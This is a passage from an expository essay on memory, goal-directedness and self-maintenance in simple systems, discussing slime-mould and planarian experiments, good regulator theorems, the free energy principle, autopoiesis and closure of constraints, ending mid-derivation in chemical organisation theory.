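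One physical state can do more than one of these jobs, since the ant's vector is also a trace of its past movements. The jobs differ in the effect of a change. Only a change to a record of the target changes what counts as success, as when turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target. If someone carries the ant ten metres east, its vector will lead it to a spot ten metres east of the nest, but it will still be looking for the nest. Flipping the bit in the T-maze likewise sends the agent to the wrong arm without changing its goal.

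### Slowing down on the hour

In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) tested whether the mould *Physarum* retains a trace of past inputs. Each mould crawled along a narrow lane in warm, damp air (26 degrees Celsius and 90 per cent humidity). Three times, usually an hour apart, the experimenters made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes (23 degrees and 60 per cent), and the mould slowed down each time. They then kept the air warm and damp, but many moulds still slowed down when the fourth cool, dry spell would have come.

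In 121 trials with a one-hour interval, 30 per cent of the moulds showed one such slowdown, 20 per cent two and 10 per cent three. The other 40 per cent showed none, though the experimenters did not count slowdowns that came slightly early or late. They found the effect at every interval they tried, from 30 to 90 minutes.

After the slowdowns had died away, a single cool, dry spell made 33 to 63 per cent of the moulds slow again an hour later, depending on when the spell came. A single spell contains no information about an interval, so this looks like recall. But the effect appeared only with the one-hour interval, not with 40 or 80 minutes, so Saigusa and colleagues doubted that the mould can really recall. A natural rhythm of about an hour may have contributed. The first result is safer because it didn't depend on one particular interval.

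Their explanation relies on chemical oscillators, which speed the mould up in one part of their cycle and slow it down in another. A mould contains many of these, with a wide range of periods. Let θ be an oscillator's phase, which runs from 0, where it adds most to the mould's speed, through ½, where it adds least, to 1, which is the same point as 0. In their model,

dθ/d*t* = ω + ε*H*(*t*) sin(2πθ) + noise,

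where ω is the oscillator's natural frequency, *H* is 1 during a dry spell and 0 otherwise, and ε is the strength of the push. During a spell the sine term pushes every oscillator towards ½. An oscillator with a period of one hour is near ½ again when the next spell begins, so each spell adds to the effect of the last. An oscillator with a period of 40 minutes has gone through one and a half cycles by then and is near 0, where the sine term pushes oscillators apart. After three spells, the oscillators with periods close to an hour are in step, and they keep slowing the mould down together once an hour.

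Oscillators with slightly different periods then drift out of step, and the mould's speed becomes steady. But oscillators with exactly the same period stay in step, so the mould does not return to its original condition. One more spell can bring the different groups back into step.

The model is an alternative to the idea that the mould works out when the next dry spell is due. It is compatible with the claim that the mould has a memory, because the present phases of the oscillators carry a trace of the past. It is less clear whether the slowdowns are directed at a goal. Dry spells can seriously damage the smallest moulds, so slowing down before one arrives might protect them, but the experiment did not test this. Saigusa and colleagues concede that such rhythms are uncommon in nature, and infer that the mould has a general capacity to learn rhythms it has never met. The slowdowns could equally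 be a by-product of having oscillators, just as a swing keeps moving for a while after someone stops pushing it.

### Worms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece from the middle of the worm normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back, and then stops growing. It may stop because it contains a record of the target body.

Neighbouring cells in planarian worms exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions. In *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009) briefly blocked these channels in planarian fragments. Fragments from just in front of the tail all grew a second head in place of a tail. The worms grew two heads again after later cuts, with no further treatment.

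In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) kept fragments from the middle of the worm in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions and washes out of the tissue within a day. Of nearly 600 fragments, 25 per cent grew two heads, 72 per cent looked normal, and about 3 per cent had irregular shapes and no eyes. When the experimenters cut the heads off 100 two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again.

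When Durant and colleagues cut 155 of the normal-looking drug-treated worms in plain water, 23 per cent grew two heads. The rest still looked normal, but about the same proportion of them grew two heads after further cuts. Before cutting, the normal-looking worms had matched untreated ones in head and tail tissue, the activity of an early head gene and the distribution of dividing cells, but they differed in voltage. In an untreated planarian, the voltage across cell membranes is smaller near the head than near the tail. The normal-looking worms that went on to grow two heads also had a region of low voltage at the tail end.

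To test whether the voltage mattered, the experimenters cut two-headed worms and gave them a drug that increases the voltage across cell membranes. Of 102 worms, 34 per cent grew back with a single head, and these continued to regrow only one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms in the control group grew two heads again. Among the normal-looking worms, the drug reduced the share that grew two heads to 1 per cent.

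Durant and colleagues describe the voltage pattern both as a "pattern memory" and as a bistable switch, which are different claims. If the worm has a stored target, its cells build until the body matches a record of the right anatomy, much as a heater runs until the room reaches the set temperature. Daniel Lobo takes a similar view in *A dynamic architecture of life*, writing that the organism must contain the specification of its target form. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, goes further and treats both bodies and minds as systems that pursue goals.

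A bistable switch needs no such record. A marble on a surface with two hollows can rest in either one, and pushing it over the ridge between them has a permanent effect, although nothing on the surface represents where the marble should be. Lobo is right that the cause of the final form must be largely in the organism, but that cause could be the shape of the organism's dynamics rather than a stored record of that form.

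Several findings favour a second stable state. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* reports that blocking the protein beta-catenin also produces two-headed worms, and that one untreated culture contained four. These similar outcomes are easier to explain if such different events could push a worm into the same stable state than if each had to write the same new target. *The role of early bioelectric signals* also links the difference between head and tail to a system of mutual repression. When two processes suppress each other, whichever becomes stronger tends to stay stronger, so a wound can settle into one of two states without a description of the whole body.

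The normal-looking worms are the best evidence for a stored target, because some of them will regrow a different anatomy from the one they have now. But a worm that had stored a two-headed target should regrow two heads every time, and these worms did so in about a quarter of cases. They behave more like a marble near the top of a ridge, which can roll either way when disturbed. Durant and colleagues propose a similar model, in which a signal along the body normally makes the standard form almost certain and the drug weakens that signal.

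The trace may consist of more than voltage, which the dye revealed only in the outermost cells. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a computer model of planarian regeneration, tested its predictions and concluded that the nervous system helps determine which end becomes the head. A changed arrangement of nerves might therefore carry some of the effect from one cut to the next.

The evidence for a stored target would be stronger if experimenters could set one variable to many values and get a matching body each time, as they can with a thermostat's dial. The nearest result is in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, where octanol caused another planarian species to grow heads shaped like those of related species, although its genes had not changed. There were more than two outcomes, but chance determined which head each worm grew.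 The planarian experiments are strong evidence of memory, and a small number of stable states explains most of their results.

### Fungi and magnets

Šekrst (2026) argues in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* that an organism has memory when a past encounter changes its structure in a way that biases what it does later. The change must also help regulate the conditions the organism needs to stay alive, but no part of it has to stand for the thing encountered. A bent branch carries a trace of past forces, but Šekrst does not count this as memory because the bend plays no part in keeping the tree alive.

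Dependence on the past is one of Šekrst's four criteria for "minimal cognition". The organism must also use feedback to guide its behaviour, keep its internal conditions within survivable limits, and adapt over different time scales in ways that prepare it for the future. Šekrst offers these criteria as a threshold and does not claim that they define cognition in general.

One of the main examples is a wood-rotting fungus. Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy let it grow from one block of wood across soil to a second block. They then moved the first block to fresh soil, and the fungus regrew mostly from the side that had faced the second block. Šekrst knows of no independent replication, and acknowledges that this side may simply have carried more fragments able to start new growth, but replies that a lasting structural bias towards a past resource is what memory consists in. This reply is consistent,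 but it leaves only the survival requirement to distinguish the fungus from the bent branch. The fresh soil had no second block to find, so although the experiment showed a trace, it did not show that the trace helped the fungus.

Experiments on heat come closer to meeting the requirement. Andrade-Linares and colleagues warmed 19 species of soil fungi to 35 degrees and later to 40. In eight species, the earlier warming improved growth during the later heat. For some fast-growing fungi, this benefit had a half-life of five to six hours. Others call this acclimation rather than memory, and Šekrst accepts that the two may lie on a continuum. Under either name, the earlier warming left a trace that helped these fungi cope with later heat.

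Without a requirement of this kind, memory is very common. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, defines memory as the means of storing and retrieving information, a definition that includes computers. A steel bar also qualifies because it has hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on past inputs as well as present ones. Suppose a magnetic field stronger than one unit to the right makes the bar's north pole point right, a field stronger than one unit to the left makes it point left, and weaker fields leave it as it is. With no field, the pole points the way the last strong field set it. The bar therefore holds one bit about its past, which affects how it later turns a compass needle.

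Yet neither direction is a goal for the bar. If a strong field reverses the bar's magnetization, it stays reversed, and nothing in the bar restores the earlier direction. The bar resists weak fields, but only in the way the marble resists small pushes.

The same bar could supply the memory for a robot in the T-maze. A light sensor at the entrance sends current through a coil to set the bar's direction, and a magnetic switch at the junction turns the robot left or right according to that direction. The robot finds the food every time. If someone swaps the wires between the switch and the wheels, the bar stores the same bit just as reliably, but the robot goes to the empty arm every time. With no memory, it would find the food 50 per cent of the time. In both robots, someone who knew how the sensor set the bar could tell from its direction which arm held the food.

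## Whether successful control requires a model of the environment

One could call the magnetized bar in the T-maze robot a model of the maze. But a model is not sufficient for control, as the robot with swapped wires showed. Several theorems are supposed to show that a model is at least necessary. Their definitions of "model" differ, and a theorem that covers more regulators usually implies less about what is inside them.

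### The good regulator theorem

Engineers had often built a model of a system before designing a regulator for it, but regarded this as one method among several. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that modelling the system was necessary. They concluded that a brain, too, must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

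In their setup, an event *S* in the system and a response *R* by the regulator together determine an outcome *Z*. The events have fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event. A regulator is optimal if no other rule gives *Z* a lower entropy. A regulator is a model of the system if *R* is a function of *S*, meaning it always responds to the same event in the same way.

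The coin on the table, which is equally likely to show heads or tails, illustrates the idea of the proof. If a controller leaves heads alone but turns tails over only half the time, the coin ends up heads 75 per cent of the time, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Turning tails over more often makes the two outcomes more unequal and lowers the entropy, which reaches zero when the controller always turns tails over. In general, if a regulator gives two responses to the same event and they lead to different outcomes, shifting probability from one response to the other lowers the entropy in at least one direction. An optimal regulator therefore never responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes.

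An optimal regulator can respond to the same situation in different ways, as long as the outcome is the same. Someone who always turns tails over, but picks the left or right hand at random, controls the coin perfectly, even though what the coin shows does not fully determine the response. Conant and Ashby remove this variation by keeping only one of the equivalent responses, such as always using the left hand, which leaves the outcome unchanged. They call the result the simplest optimal regulator. They acknowledge that only this kind has to be a model, but call other optimal regulators unnecessarily complex.

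The mathematician John Baez questioned in 2016 whether the paper proves what its title claims. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. A regulator that merely copied this state to its output would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function may be constant. A device that presses every coin heads-up responds the same way whatever the coin shows, so it is a model of the coin by this definition.

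Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a memory. The regulator receives some information early, stores part of it, and later receives more information that determines which task it faces. Suppose the light at the entrance to the T-maze is faint. On some trips it indicates a 60 per cent chance that the food is in the left arm, and on others 90 per cent. If the agent only has to choose an arm, it should go left in both cases and needs to remember only "left". But suppose the agent can sometimes take a smaller meal at the junction, worth three quarters as much as the food, instead of entering an arm. It should take the meal at 60 per cent and refuse it at 90, so its memory has to distinguish the two cases.

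With a wide enough range of offers, the agent would have to distinguish every probability. Wentworth proves that if a regulator acts optimally, faces a sufficiently varied set of later tasks and stores no more than it needs, the contents of its memory correspond one to one with the probabilities of the system's states, given the early information. This is a much better definition of a model, but many regulators don't meet the proof's conditions. A thermostat has only one task, and evolution doesn't reliably remove all the unnecessary information that an organism stores.

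### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Francis and Wonham published a more exact result for linear systems, the internal model principle. It applies to controllers that remove the effect of a whole class of disturbances, such as all constant disturbances.

A controller that acts on an error receives a reading of zero while regulation is perfect, so its own dynamics have to produce the response to a continuing disturbance. In the heated room, the accumulated error *z* stays constant when the error is zero, so it can match a constant outdoor temperature but not a steadily falling one. A second store that accumulates *z* can keep growing when the error is zero. This removes the lasting error under a steady fall if the store's effect on the heater is weak enough to keep the room stable. To cancel a daily cycle, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of one day.

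Baltieri and colleagues state the principle for systems that need not be linear. They say one system models another if each state of the modelled system can be matched to a state of the model, and the matching still holds as both systems change. Suppose noon in the weather cycle corresponds to the top of the oscillator's swing. If both run for six hours from there, the oscillator must end at the phase that corresponds to the weather cycle's new state. Every state of the model must also be matched to at least one state of the modelled system, and may be matched to many.

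Their proof assumes that the controller and the room do not affect the weather, and that the whole system reaches its target states from every starting point and stays there. It also assumes that the controller stops responding to the room once the system reaches the target. Under these assumptions, the controller models the combined system of weather, room and controller. To show that it models the weather alone, one must also assume that, once the system has settled, each state of the weather occurs with exactly one state of the room and controller.

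Baltieri and colleagues regard this last assumption as hard to justify. They also point out that many controllers don't meet the assumption about not responding. If noise keeps disturbing the room while it is within an acceptable range, a controller has to keep reacting to hold it there. The definition of a model also has trivial cases. A controller with a single state counts as a model of every system without inputs, because all of the system's states can be assigned to that single state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem use definitions so permissive that they provide no evidence that an agent needs an internal model to act optimally.

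The Bayesian interpretation connects this kind of model with beliefs. A Bayesian reasoner starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world and revises them after each observation. Baltieri and colleagues use a simpler version, in which a belief is the set of states that are still possible. They show that a controller with a model in the engineering sense can be interpreted as holding and updating such beliefs. These beliefs keep up with the environment, but observations never change them, much as someone might keep track of the time by counting seconds without ever looking at a clock.

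### What a lamp believes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop most of these assumptions. They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that change state in steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The environment then changes, depending on its state and the action, and produces a sensor reading. The agent's state changes in response to that reading.

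An observer chooses a good set, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Success can depend on the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or on the agent itself, such as its body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of combinations that the joint dynamics never leave. If the agent and environment start in the regulating set, they stay in the good set forever.

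In one example, the environment has two states, day and night, which alternate at each step. The agent is a lamp, which succeeds if it is on at night and off by day. One version of the lamp has a light sensor that turns it on in the dark and off when it is bright. Another has a timer that switches it between on and off at every step, regardless of the light.

| Now | Next step with a sensor | Next step with a timer |
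|---|---|---|
| Off, day | On, night | On, night |
| On, night | Off, day | Off, day |
| On, day | On, night | Off, night |
| Off, night | Off, day | On, day |

For both lamps, the first two rows form a regulating set *R*, because each leads to the other. To find out what the lamp "believes" in state *x*, the observer lists the environment states that occur with *x* in that set:

*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

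When the lamp is on, the only such state is night, so the observer can interpret the lamp as believing that it is night. When the lamp is off, the observer can interpret it as believing that it is day.

These beliefs also update correctly. When the lamp with a sensor is off, it believes that it is day. Someone who held that belief and knew how day and night alternate would expect night next, and a dark reading would confirm it. After that reading the lamp turns on, and when it is on it believes that it is night. Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs derived from a set of combinations update consistently if and only if the dynamics never leave that set. A consistent update may lose information but may not rule out a state that is still possible. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and, whenever those beliefs are consistent, as believing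 that its goal is satisfied.

If the goal is instead that the room must never be dark, a lamp that is always on succeeds completely. This agent has only one state, which occurs during both day and night, so its belief is always "it is day or night", whatever its readings. It still has a model according to the theorem, but the model contains no information about which state the environment is in.

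Virgo and colleagues use the trivial model, which has a single belief that never changes, to explain apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no obvious internal model. A doorstop is an extreme case, since it holds a door open just by being there. Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the doorstop has only this one belief, whereas a detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that depend on the evidence. Many agents fall in between, relying partly on their own changing states and partly on how their surroundings behave.

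As a result, "every good regulator has a model" no longer implies much about how a regulator works. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by building a model, because the model may be trivial. Even an informative model reveals little about how the system copes with disturbances. If a power cut leaves the timer lamp off for one night, that lamp will be wrong at every later step, while the lamp with the sensor recovers at the next. Yet the observer attributes the same beliefs to both lamps, because a regulating set only has to keep the system inside it once it is there, not bring the system back after a disturbance. This definition of a good regulator therefore doesn't require persistence.

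The beliefs attributed to a system also depend on the observer's choices. Suppose the lamp with a sensor has the easier goal of never leaving the room dark. The observer can keep the same regulating set or add the combination "on, day", which leads back into that set. With the larger set, the lamp no longer counts as certain that it is night when it is on, although nothing about the lamp has changed. The observer could also treat the cycle of day and night as the agent and attribute to it beliefs about the lamp. Virgo and colleagues accept this and regard a model as part of a stance that an observer takes towards a system, much like the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. They add that the patterns in the dynamics that allow the interpretation are real.

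### Regulation as compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines a model by the information that a regulator and its world share. The definition uses the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x*. A record of a million zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one. If *W* is a program for the world and *R* a program for the regulator, the information they share is

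*M*(*W*:*R*) = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*).

*M* is the number of bits saved by describing the regulator and the world together. The regulator contains a model of the world if *M* is positive, apart from small correction terms.

The measure of success is also a difference in complexity. Let Δ be the complexity of the world's output with the regulator off, minus its complexity with the regulator on. A regulator that keeps a room near 20 degrees makes the temperature record easier to compress, so Δ is positive. Ruffini assumes that the world and the regulator are deterministic and that shorter programs are more probable beforehand, with each extra bit halving the probability. The probability that a particular pair *W* and *R* produced the regulated output is then at most

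*C* · 2^(*M*(*W*:*R*) − Δ),

where *C* is a constant. If Δ is 20 bits and a pair shares only 10, the limit on its probability is about a thousandth of the limit for a pair that shares 20. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it very unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

This definition covers regulators that the internal model principle leaves out. An ordinary on/off thermostat lets the temperature swing around its target and keeps no running total of the error, so it lacks the internal model needed for exact regulation. Ruffini counts it as having a small model because its rule reflects facts about the room, such as the fact that heating warms it.

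But the conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. For example, a machine might produce a complicated pattern unless someone presses its stop button at the start. A regulator that only presses the button can make Δ arbitrarily large, even though it contains only a few bits of information and so can share no more than that with the machine. The bound still holds for this pair, but more shared information makes a pair more probable only if the complexities of the world and the regulator are held fixed, a condition Ruffini mentions. A large Δ alone therefore doesn't show that a regulator contains much information about its world. Also, no program can compute *K* in general, so Ruffini suggests using ordinary compression software, which gives only an upper limit on the complexity.

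### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent and reach a much stronger conclusion. They define a world model as an approximation, with a known error bound, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Such a model can predict what would happen under any plan. They prove that a world model can be recovered from the behaviour of any agent that is competent at enough goals, however the agent was built or trained.

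The environment must have finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. Its transition probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent's goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is zero for an optimal agent.

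The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which one it pursues. Suppose a lever works on 70 per cent of pulls. The agent may aim for the lever to work at most *k* times in a hundred pulls, or for it to work more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one or the other. When *k* is 50, a competent agent chooses "more than 50". When *k* is 90, it chooses "at most 90". Someone who varies *k* will find that the agent switches near 70, which reveals the probability that the lever works. The error in a probability recovered by this kind of questioning is at most

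√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with an even chance, an optimal agent that can handle goals of 51 steps must encode the probability to within 0.1. An agent with only half the best possible chance of success must be equally accurate if it can handle goals of 101 steps. An agent that can handle long goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it often fails. It can still remain ignorant of rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the optimal agent with 51-step goals can be wrong by up to about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

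Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not extend to agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's behaviour need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Suppose one lever works 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. An agent that wants a lever to work on the next pull chooses the first, but it would do the same if the figures were 51 and 49, because it only has to know which action is better. If both levers worked equally often, either choice would be optimal whatever the probability was.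 An agent with a hundred pulls ahead of it has to compare how often one lever works with a given number, which it can do reliably only if it has information about the probability.

Wentworth's repair and this theorem both derive a model from the variety of tasks a system may face. A lamp or a thermostat faces only one, so neither result applies to it. The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour across many goals contains the information in a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. It is unclear how far the theorem extends to environments that an agent can only partly observe, as is usual for organisms.

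### Models that reach into the future

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes perception and action with a single quantity. It supposes that a system's internal states encode probabilities for the hidden states of its surroundings, and that a generative model gives the probability of each observation. The free energy *F* is

*F* = −log *P*(*o*) + *D*,

where *P*(*o*) is the probability that the model gives to the observation *o*. The first term is therefore large when the observation is surprising. *D* measures how far the encoded probabilities are from the ones that Bayes' rule gives after the observation.

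Suppose a model assigns equal probability to day and night, and gives a bright reading a probability of 90 per cent by day and 10 per cent by night. The overall probability of a bright reading is then one half, so its surprise is 1 bit. If the system still treats day and night as equally likely after a bright reading, *D* is about 0.74 bits and *F* is about 1.74. Raising the probability of day to 90 per cent, which corresponds to perception, reduces *D* to zero and *F* to 1. The system can also reduce its free energy by acting to change what it observes. If its model gives a reading of 20 degrees a high probability, a reading of 17 is surprising, and turning on the heater makes later readings less so. This description treats the target temperature as an expectation.

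Virgo and colleagues note that some versions of the principle use a map much like the one that assigns beliefs to the lamp, though they don't know whether the two are related in any precise way. The resemblance suggests a similar problem, since the description may fit a great many systems. Proponents apply the principle to a cup of tea cooling to room temperature and to natural selection.

Some of them therefore use temporal depth to separate purposive systems from the rest. A model has temporal depth if it covers the future consequences of the system's possible actions. A cup of tea cools without such a model, but someone who adds cold milk does so because she expects it to cool the tea. Systems with such models can be described as choosing the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is the expected cost minus the expected gain in information. For example, a careful sip might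 burn her tongue, but she would also learn how hot the tea is.

But a predictive description also fits pendulums. When the two pendulum clocks on one beam are in step, an observer can tell from the position and speed of either pendulum where the other is. If the observer treats being in step as the good set, even though it is hardly the pendulums' goal, the beliefs read off each pendulum are accurate and far from trivial, and they change at every moment. They also extend into the future, because anyone who knows the state of one pendulum and how the clocks work can calculate where the other will be in an hour.

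A proponent can reply that a pendulum doesn't compare the consequences of different actions. This is a good reply, but it relies on how the system selects its actions, which the predictive description alone does not specify. If the tea drinker learned that the milk was hot, she would not pour it, whereas a pendulum responds to a change in the beam only once the change reaches it.

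## How a system maintains the conditions of its own existence

A rock and a candle flame may each look unchanged after an hour, but for different reasons. The rock lasts because it changes slowly. If the weather wears a hundredth of a millimetre off its surface each year, it loses only a centimetre in a thousand years. The material in the flame changes constantly, as wax vapour and oxygen enter and water vapour and carbon dioxide leave a moment later. The flame keeps its shape only while the burning continues.

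A system is precarious if it would break down once its own activity stopped. A candle flame is precarious because putting a lid over it puts it out, and removing the lid doesn't bring it back. A rock is not precarious, since it lasts at least as long sealed in a jar as it would outside. A dry seed is harder to classify, because nearly all its activity has stopped and yet it may sprout years later.

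The parts of a precarious system may depend on the whole for their existence, as those of an organism do. By contrast, Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, point out that the pieces of a broken rock do not dissolve and the components of a computer survive when someone takes it apart.

### A candle flame

A candle flame keeps burning partly because it produces several of the conditions it needs. According to NSTA, the American association of science teachers, the flame's heat melts the wax near the wick, and the liquid rises through the wick by capillary action. Near the top, it turns to vapour and reacts with oxygen, which releases more heat. The hot gas rises and draws fresh air in at the base of the flame. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) note in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* that this current also carries away the burnt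 gases.

A candle flame counts as self-maintaining because it supplies its own heat, although it makes neither wax nor oxygen and someone had to light it. Some systems contribute even less to the conditions they depend on. When a shallow layer of liquid is hot enough underneath, it forms a pattern of hexagonal cells, in each of which billions of molecules circulate together. Mossio and his co-authors count these cells as self-maintaining because the molecules' motion creates the pattern and the pattern determines which way each molecule turns. But unlike the flame, the cells do nothing to maintain the heat they depend on.

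When the wax runs low, the flame shrinks and uses wax more slowly, but this is the same process at a lower rate and brings no more wax. The burning that sustains the flame also uses up the candle. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, thinks that all self-organised systems have this problem, because they maximise the flow of energy or material through them and so undermine the conditions they depend on. Physicists dispute whether any such principle holds in general, but the candle example doesn't depend on it.

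### Switching between activities

The philosopher Mark Bickhard calls a system recursively self-maintaining if it can switch between ways of maintaining itself as conditions change. Such a system maintains its own ability to maintain itself. For example, baker's yeast in a sugary liquid ferments the sugar and releases alcohol. If oxygen is present when the sugar runs out, the yeast makes different enzymes and lives on the alcohol.

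A yeast cell that switched activities at random would often have the wrong enzymes, so something in the cell must differ depending on whether sugar is present, and that difference must select what the cell does. Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, follows Bickhard in treating this kind of selection as the simplest form of representation. This notion of representation is narrower than the one in the theorem about the lamp, under which even a doorstop has a belief. Because a yeast cell selects what it does, it can fail in a way that a flame cannot, by selecting the wrong activity when the right one is available.

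Switching alone does not make a system self-maintaining. A hospital's power supply switches to a generator when the mains fail, but people still have to refuel and repair the generator.

### Systems that make their own parts

A cell makes nearly all the parts it uses, unlike a candle flame, which makes heat and a draught but not its wick. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the cell's kind of organisation. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which interact to regenerate the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a unit. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own components. In a cell, enzymes speed up the reactions that produce more enzymes and the materials for a membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes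 together. The cell keeps this organisation as its molecules are replaced.

Maturana and Varela took the cell as the minimal example of a self-maintaining system and doubted that anything smaller would qualify. They called living systems purposeless and regarded purposes as part of an observer's description, although Varela later argued that life has a purpose of its own.

García-Valdecasas objects that autocatalysis, in which a substance speeds up its own production, already meets Maturana and Varela's definition. Hardly anyone would call that process alive or purposive. The objection depends on how strictly one reads "unit". Maturana and Varela could require a unit to make its own boundary, which would exclude a substance dissolved in a beaker.

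Montévil and Mossio object instead to how the theory explains closure. It describes a living system as open to matter and energy but closed in its organisation, and they find no clear account of what has to be closed. A circle of causes can't be enough, because the water cycle is also one and is not an organism. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and the sea supplies the clouds that bring rain.

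### Closure of constraints

To say what is closed, Montévil and Mossio distinguish processes from constraints. In a process, one thing changes into another. A constraint affects how the process goes but comes through it unchanged. More exactly, *C* is a constraint on the change from *A* to *B* at a timescale *τ* if two conditions hold:

1. The change goes differently under the influence of *C*.
2. The features of *C* that make this difference stay the same at the timescale *τ*.

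Whether something is a constraint depends on the process and the timescale. Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, which diffusion through the body would not do, and they keep their shape while the blood circulates. Over months, however, they change as new vessels grow. Similarly, an enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up. It binds to another molecule during the reaction but returns to its original form by the end, and it breaks down only much later.

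The heart seems to be a counterexample because it appears to lose energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that this energy comes from chemical fuel in the muscle cells. The heart's structure only directs the release of that energy and is much the same after each beat.

Constraints wear out over longer periods, so something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second constrains a process that produces features the first needs to act. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on the messenger RNA that encodes it, neither of which is used up in making the enzyme.

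A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member and has another member that depends on it. "Directly" means that no later process in producing some needed feature comes between them. The set must also not be divisible into two sets that are each closed on their own, so two separate cells count as two systems.

### A membrane and an enzyme

A hypothetical compartment, far simpler than a cell, consists of a membrane around some enzyme molecules. Food enters through the membrane, and each enzyme molecule turns it into the fatty molecules that make up the membrane, producing one every millisecond. The membrane keeps losing these fatty molecules, and without new ones it would leak within an hour. The enzyme molecules last a few hours, and new ones form inside from fragments too large to escape. These fragments take about a minute to join up, and they do so only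 when the membrane keeps them crowded together.

The enzyme is a constraint on the production of fatty molecules, and the membrane is a constraint on the joining of the fragments. Each depends on the other, so together they form a closed set. Without the enzyme, the membrane would leak, the fragments would drift apart and no new enzyme would form. If the membrane were removed instead, the existing enzyme would keep working for a while, but no new enzyme would replace it.

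The glass dish around the compartment is also a constraint, since it stops the liquid from flowing away. But nothing in the compartment makes or repairs the dish, so it lies outside the closed set. A pigment that the enzyme produced as a by-product would also lie outside the set if neither the membrane nor the enzyme depended on it.

The enzyme and the membrane depend on each other but act on different timescales. The enzyme acts within a millisecond, during which the membrane hardly changes. The membrane acts over a minute and needs a steady run of reactions in that time, up to 60,000 from each enzyme molecule, because each reaction supplies only one fatty molecule. Montévil and Mossio hold that every closed set of constraints includes dependence on both slower and faster constraints. If each constraint depended only on slower ones, the chain of dependences would never lead back to the first.

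This definition of closure excludes the water cycle. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, so they are stages of a process rather than constraints on it. The main constraints are the ground and the sun, which the cycle doesn't produce. The exclusion is less clear-cut for river channels, because running water carves the channel that then guides it. But for the cycle to count as closed, the channel would also have to help maintain another constraint that it depends on.

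The candle flame probably fails too, because the wick constrains the flow of wax and the flame burns the wick instead of building it. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues called the flame closed, but they meant only that the flame and the chemical reactions sustain each other. They also denied that parts of a flame have functions, because all its ingredients contribute to one overall pattern. In the imaginary compartment, by contrast, one can say separately what the membrane and the enzyme contribute.

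### Keeping up with losses

Closure shows what replaces each part, but not whether replacement keeps up with loss. Chemical organisation theory, which Busseniers and colleagues use to model goals, provides a way to check. It describes a system as a list of chemical species and the reactions between them. Suppose there are two species, food *F* and a substance *A*, and three reactions:

1. Food flows in.
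2. *F* + *A* → 2*A*
3. *A* decays.

In this theory, a set of species is "closed" if its reactions never produce a species outside the set. This differs from closure of constraints. The set is self-maintaining if all its reactions can run at rates above zero without any species declining. A set that is both closed and self-maintaining is an organisation.

Let the rates of the three reactions be *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. The second reaction uses up one *A* and makes two, a net gain of one, so

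change in *F* = *v*₁ − *v*₂

change in *A* = *v*₂ − *v*₃.

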